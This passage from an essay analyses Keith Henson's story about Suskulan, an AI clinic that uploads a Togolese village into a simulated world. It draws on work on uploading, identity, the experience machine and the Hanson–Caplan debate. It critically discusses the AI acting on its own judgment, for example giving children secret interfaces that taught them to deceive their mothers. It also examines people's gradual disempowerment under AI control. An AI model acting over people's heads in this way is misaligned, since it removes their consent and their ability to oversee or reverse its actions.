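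If that is right, a 12-year-old bears much less of the responsibility, but the rest isn't spread evenly back to the Stone Age. Responsibility depends on what people could foresee and could have done differently. The first toolmaker could foresee little beyond the next meal. Whoever released the clinic design could foresee that others would build clinics, and the Foundation chose to put one in every village. Suskulan could foresee the most, because it projected the consequences before it answered. The narrator takes a long view that presents them all as links in one chain, which understates the responsibility of those who knew the most.

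### The "hicks" and the visitors

Lothar and Mabo drive away from the tata laughing about the "hicks" who think they won the bargain, and joking in mock dialect about who will get the lice next time and who will carry the gun. "Hicks" is a character's word, and Henson may intend it to reflect badly on the two men. But the narrator is not much more respectful of the Tamberma, a real people of northern Togo and Benin. He puts their illiteracy at 99% and has the elders wildly inflate the value of their fetish. The trade reverses the old colonial bargain of trinkets for land, since here the villagers hand over the trinket, yet the joke still depends on the villagers not understanding what they have bought. However, the northern boy and Zaba understand more about the clinics than the men who plant them.

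Nobody seems to have published a criticism of this portrayal, and no later title in the index of the *Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, which runs to 2014, refers to the story. An earlier article in the journal, Núñez-Mujica's *Employing Geoethics to Avoid Negative Nanotechnology Scenarios in Developing Countries*, called for measures to protect poorer countries, but the danger it discussed was a loss of foreign trade.

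Pambazuka News, a pan-African news site, criticized a pattern in articles about nanotechnology and clean water in Africa. They present a horrific problem, such as 6,000 deaths a day, and then some promising research, until the reader concludes that nobody could say no. K'rekou's cure works on readers in the same way, with a child crying in pain in the morning and wanting to play by noon. *New technologies and the threat to sovereignty in Africa*, by Manji, Kane and colleagues, treats nanotechnology as one of several technologies that raise the question of who decides. Not all African governments share the critics' suspicion. Pambazuka News also reported that the 19 member states of the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa ended a summit by urging the use of nanotechnology. The continent therefore had bodies that could have given or refused the kind of consent Rothblatt wanted, at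 least before the story's catastrophe.

Asking whether each person consented may also be too narrow a test. Ewuoso (2023), in *Germline Gene Editing Applications and the Afro-communitarian Ubuntu Philosophy*, judges uses of gene editing by a norm based on the value of communal relationships. The Tamberma may not share that philosophy, and Ewuoso isn't writing about simulated worlds. But by a similar standard, Suskulan deserves credit for slowing Zaba's lessons so that she wouldn't grow apart from her family. The secret interfaces would be wrong by that standard even if every child was delighted with them, because using them taught the children to deceive their mothers.

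## Whether an empty village means its people were lost

Suskulan could have handled consent badly and still left the villagers better off, just as a surgeon who operates without permission wrongs the patient but may save the patient's life. A defender who says nobody in the tata was lost has to show that the people in the spirit world are the same people who lived in the village, that life there is at least as good, and that they can come back. The first claim matters most, because if it is false, the villagers are dead and other people are living in the palaces.

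### Where Zaba was for nine days

Henson describes only Zaba's transfer in detail. Her mind moved in stages from her cold brain to fast computers, while the machines kept the brain's memories up to date. It moved back as the computers slowed and the brain warmed, without a break in her awareness.

The scanning Chalmers describes can be destructive, as when someone freezes a brain and records it layer by layer, or nondestructive, leaving the brain intact. In gradual uploading, a tiny device attaches to each neuron, learns to imitate it and then replaces it. Zaba's treatment is partly gradual and partly nondestructive, because the machines take over her brain's work in stages but keep the neurons and later return the work to them.

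Philosophers disagree about whether she would be conscious while computers did the work of her brain. Some think only living tissue can be conscious. Chalmers thinks the right organisation is probably enough, and imagines someone's neurons being swapped one at a time for perfect substitutes. If consciousness disappeared, it would either vanish when one tiny part was replaced or fade while the person went on insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would remain. His argument assumes that the substitutes copy everything that matters about a neuron, as the machines in the story can.

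The person in the computer could be conscious without being Zaba, since an exact twin would be conscious too. Chalmers gives an argument on each side of whether a person would survive sudden, destructive uploading, using an imaginary man called Dave. In the first, someone uploads Dave and leaves his brain intact. The man who walks away seems to be Dave, and the one in the computer seems to be a copy. If the computer version isn't Dave then, it is hard to see how destroying the original brain would turn it into him. In the second, a surgeon replaces 1% of Dave's brain with artificial parts each month for 100 months. No single replacement seems enough to end his life, so the wholly artificial Dave at the end should still be Dave. Chalmers is unsure which conclusion to accept about sudden, destructive uploading, but he is reasonably confident that people would survive the gradual kind.

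Zaba's case avoids the difficulty in the first argument only because Suskulan keeps her brain cold, so there are never two of her awake at once. If it had warmed the brain and left the computers running, two girls would have remembered weeding the same garden, and both would have had a claim to her parents. It would be odd if the girl in the computers were Zaba only while a brain 30 metres underground stayed cold. The philosopher Derek Parfit would say that Zaba could survive as both girls, because strict identity isn't what matters.

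Zaba was also unconscious at the start of her treatment, between the shooting and her first waking, but this gap is probably the least of the problems. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, argues that people survive a halt in brain activity and uses this to defend uploading as a form of survival.

The philosopher Eric Olson argues in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that uploading can't move a person into a computer. He thinks a person is a material thing, probably an organism, and a material thing can't move unless some of its matter moves too. It can replace all its parts gradually, as bodies do, but not all at once. On his view, no computer could once have been an embryo, as a person was.

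On this view Zaba survives her treatment, but only because her body was lying under the village the whole time. The girl who learned English in the computers was somebody else, and Zaba woke up with that girl's memories and would have no way of knowing they weren't her own.

This creates a problem for Henson's defence of uploading. In the message that Clark quoted, Henson said that continuous memory across the two states makes it "hard to deny that a person exists in the uploaded state". That may be right, but it doesn't show that the uploaded person is the same one. The machines wrote the memories into Zaba's brain, so they would feel like her own whether or not she had the experiences herself. Her unbroken awareness as the brain took over is better evidence. Chalmers counts such continuity as an extremely strong reason to think that a person has survived. Even Olson concedes that some of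 the standard objections don't work well against gradual transfers, though he doubts that anyone would accept gradual transfers and reject sudden ones.

Philosophers were divided when a 2009 survey, which Chalmers reports, asked 931 of them whether a traveller would survive a teletransporter that destroys the body and builds a duplicate out of new matter. Their answers depended heavily on what they thought makes someone the same person over time.

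| What keeps someone the same person | Share holding the view | Traveller survives | Traveller dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological continuity | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Some further fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |
| All respondents | – | 38% | 31% |

The rest were undecided or gave other answers. A second survey, in 2020, asked about uploading itself and found opinion less favourable, with about 54% leaning towards death and 27% towards survival. Neither survey asked about a patient who gets her own brain back.

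### The people who never came back

Zaba returned to a living brain, while the last family went into the spirit world "with no intent to come out". Henson never says what became of their bodies. The clinic has enough space under the houses to keep a whole village cold, as it kept Zaba, but it could also have taken the bodies apart for their chemicals. An elder talks about going back to visit the physical world, which suggests he expects to have some kind of body, but Suskulan could make him one out of utility fog.

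If the bodies are in storage and the machines keep updating the brains, everyone in the spirit world is in Zaba's position, but for longer. At the tenfold speed of Zaba's lessons, someone who came back after two years would have twenty years of new memories in a body that hadn't aged. But people also change a great deal in twenty years of ordinary life without becoming someone else.

If the bodies are gone, whether the villagers survived depends largely on how they were moved. Chalmers would probably accept that they survived if the machines gradually took over from their neurons while they were awake. He would be much less sure if Suskulan had scanned each brain, stopped it and then started the computer version.

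Olson gives a good example of the problem with the second method. Two societies each own a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British one wants to question a replica about his philosophy and spare Wittgenstein himself more suffering, while the Austrian one wants him back to attract visitors. Both would have to do the same thing with their scans. So if starting up a scan is enough to bring back the original person, there is no difference between a person and a copy.

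If the bodies are still there, Olson's view implies that the Tamberma are lying unconscious under their own houses, neither dead nor living in the spirit world, while other people use their names and memories. I doubt many readers would describe the ending that way, and most would probably find it harder to believe after talking to an uploaded neighbour. Chalmers expects that reaction too. But people could come to accept uploading and still be wrong about it.

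### Palaces and the experience machine

If the villagers did survive, the elders' lives in palaces with simulated servants sound much like life in the experience machine that the philosopher Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a person floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. Scientists could stimulate the brain to produce any experience the person wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and the person would believe it was real.

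Nozick thought most of us would refuse, because we care about more than how life feels from the inside. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank isn't brave or kind or witty. We also want contact with a reality that people didn't make.

The spirit world does much better than the tank on the first two points. The villagers know where they are. Their neighbours are there with them, so an elder who quarrels with his brother is quarrelling with the actual man and can make up with him. Zaba's understanding of nanotechnology was still sound after she left, and she used it to work out that she could take the interface home.

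The palaces are harder to defend because of their servants. If the servants have no minds, an elder who is proud of their respect is mistaken, since they feel none, and Nozick would recognise the mistake. If Suskulan simulates them in as much detail as it simulates the villagers, then on Chalmers's account of consciousness they are probably conscious, and somebody should ask whether they want to be servants. Henson doesn't say whether they have minds. It seems more likely that they don't, since Suskulan would hardly create dozens of people to wait on one.

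The villagers' freedom to leave distinguishes their situation from Nozick's experience machine less than it may seem. Nozick let people out every two years, for ten minutes or ten hours, to choose their next two years of experiences, and still expected them to refuse to plug in. He also told readers to ignore the question of who would service the machines if everyone plugged in, but in the tata everyone has, and Suskulan services them.

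Our reluctance to enter the tank may be partly a reluctance to change. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine learning that their brain had been plugged into an experience machine by mistake. In this scenario, everything they have lived through so far has been a computer program, and they can stay connected or go back to their real life.

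He varied what the stranger said about that life. Of the students told that it was life in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. Of those told only that it was different, 46% did, and of those told that they were really a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco, half did. If people cared about reality above all else, far more of them should have wanted to leave, at least for Monaco. De Brigard concluded that many people prefer the life they already have, whether or not it is real.

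These were answers to a short story, and the students were asked to give up everyone they had ever known. The villagers would give up much less, because they remember the tata and could take their friends back with them. Even so, the results are a reason not to read too much into the fact that nobody moves back. People might well refuse the spirit world if they had never entered it and refuse to leave once they were used to it, and neither choice would show which life is better.

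### Being able to leave and wanting to

Zaba is the best witness we have because she has lived both in her body and in the simulated world, and knew the difference. When she returns to her body, it feels different, and she can't decide whether it is better or worse. Her judgment is surprisingly even, given that the simulated world later empties the village. By the end of the story, though, she has no wish to leave that world.

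She may have changed her mind because she discovered how much more there was to learn and do there. But her friends were also moving in, so the physical village had less to offer each time she visited, much as the threshold model of departures would predict. She may then have stayed because the others had gone, rather than because she found the place better. We can't tell from the story how much each reason mattered.

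The villagers are free to leave in the sense that Suskulan would let them. They may never use that freedom, but we don't normally consider people prisoners because they love their home. We would worry, though, if they would lose the desire to stay once they could look at it clearly. One way to find out would be to have them live outside together for a few months, with their old neighbours and the fields planted, and then ask them again. Suskulan offers to chase away the leopard but doesn't suggest this, although it could arrange it.

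### Whose computers are they?

Returning also depends on Suskulan. During the drought the villagers relied on the clinic for food, but they could still have walked south after the animals. In the spirit world they rely on it to see, remember, and think. Suskulan sets how fast their minds run, and they can't leave unless it gives them bodies. The elders own the clinic, as Suskulan reminds them, but they have no obvious way to enforce that claim, and whoever sends Suskulan its upgrades has more control over it than they do.

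Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make a related argument about real societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that states and economies have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. A government that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated and fairly content. If AI does the work instead, that reason weakens, and competition pushes firms and states to rely on people less. People could lose their influence over everything that matters to them, perhaps permanently, even if no AI tries to seize power.

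The tata fits the conclusion better than the mechanism. Suskulan never needed the villagers for anything except perhaps their good opinion, so they had no bargaining power to lose. Suskulan also seems to face no competition that would push it to save on computing by shutting down the palaces.

Someone who trusts Suskulan could reply that power is only a means of protecting our interests, and that a well-designed AI can protect them better than we can. It could warn people when they were about to give up something important, and carry out their wishes where they no longer had any influence. Suskulan does a little of this when it tells the elders what they own. Kulveit and colleagues' case is much weaker if AI systems everywhere do this reliably, because the competition they describe would then be between systems working for people.

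That is a good reply as long as Suskulan stays as it is. Patients depend completely on surgeons during an operation, and are usually right to, but the operation ends, and other surgeons and courts can step in if something goes wrong. The villagers have handed themselves over indefinitely to one system, and the other clinics grew from the same kind of seed, so one bad upgrade could hurt all of them at once. I think this is a serious risk, but not evidence that the villagers have already been harmed.

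*If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1994), gives an older warning about what uploaded people might do to each other. It appeared in *Extropy* five years after the magazine printed Henson's article. Hanson argued that because uploads could copy themselves quickly and cheaply, those who valued life even when it was hard or short would multiply, and wages would fall even as total wealth grew. Nobody in the spirit world seems to work for wages, and Henson shows no villager making copies. The elders can have palaces because computing is plentiful and nobody is filling it with copies of themselves, which Suskulan presumably also ensures.

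### If everyone survived

Hanson later wrote a book about such a future, *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for brain emulation). His fellow economist Bryan Caplan was disturbed by how little concern for ordinary humans he saw in the book, and asked him to rate some possible futures from 0 to 10. Hanson protested that he had written as an expert on facts, not values, but he gave ratings, which Econlib (2016) published. He gave a 2 to a future in which humans carry on without any AI until they die out naturally. He gave a 5 to reaching the age of ems, because civilisation would then have a decent chance of continuing further. If biological humans died out a year after that, he would lower the score to 4.9.

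Caplan replied that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that an infinite population of ems wouldn't make up for it. He was sure Hanson would be horrified to see robots kill everyone he knew, and couldn't understand how Hanson could be so calm about it in the abstract.

Hanson replied in the comments that a drop of 0.1 was a huge harm if the future as a whole was hugely valuable. He also accused Caplan of believing that only creatures containing a lot of oxygen atoms could be conscious or matter morally. The first answer is fair, but it still means that Hanson would accept the end of biological humanity in exchange for anything that raised the score by more than 0.1, while Caplan wouldn't accept it for any gain.

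The tata is an awkward case for Caplan because no one is killed in it. His appeal to horror works when we picture robots murdering our friends, but it has much less force when those friends are showing us round a palace. At the end of the thread, a commenter named Jared put nearly the same case to the two of them. He asked how terrible it would be, on a scale of 1 to 10, if everyone woke up one morning inside a computer, with the same mind as before and robot bodies available for almost nothing.

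If the uploads are conscious and are the same people, I don't think the empty village can be terrible in the way Caplan means. Another commenter, Peter Gerdes, doubted that humans could go extinct for good once ems existed, because making new human bodies should be easier than scanning a brain. Suskulan has every villager's genome and could probably make new bodies for them.

Even if the villagers themselves were not lost, their way of life has ended. Nobody weeds the fields, fills the granaries or mends the walls after the rains, though Suskulan keeps the houses in good repair, as a museum might. If extinction is bad only because of the deaths and suffering that lead to it, there is little to regret, since the last villagers moved out in good health. People who think a culture or a species is worth continuing for its own sake will regret the loss however happy the emigrants are. They will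 also want to know whether there are any new children, and the last scene doesn't mention any.

### The leopard

Someone on Hanson's side can read the last scene as a comedy about landlords. The elders are well and still laugh at the leopard that urinated on the Land Rover. The leopard needs somewhere to sleep and they don't, so they let it into the village, after first asking about their own visits. On this reading, they are being neighbourly and giving some land back to wildlife without hurting anyone.

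Caplan's side would point out that the elders are watching their own houses on video, from inside a simulation of the clinic they once walked into. They speak of the physical world as a place to visit. Their discomfort at being reminded that they own the tata may mean that they haven't thought about it for some time. And if Hanson is wrong and uploads aren't conscious, there is nobody in the palaces either, and the leopard is the only conscious creature left in the scene.

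The remarks in which Henson comes closest to commenting on the ending suggest that he leans toward the first reading. When he forwarded Drexler's newsletter in 2025, he said that the motives he had given Suskulan had seemed like a good idea. People don't usually talk that way about a machine they invented as a warning. In the 2026 exchange with Clark, he compared his thoughts on reaching "the upload era" to Woody Allen's. Clark supplied the joke, in which Allen says he would rather achieve immortality by not dying than through his work. Henson's second choice is cryonic storage at Alcor. He plainly hopes to move into a computer one day and doesn't think of it as dying.

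Henson did, however, write the elders' discomfort into the scene, and he ended it with the leopard instead of the palaces. The leopard lives there until it dies. People could have visited in that time, with the leopard waiting outside the wall until they left, but it's unlikely that anyone moved back in. Wild leopards seldom live much beyond 15 years, and this one was already marking tyres when the seed arrived, so its stay is evidence about perhaps the first decade.
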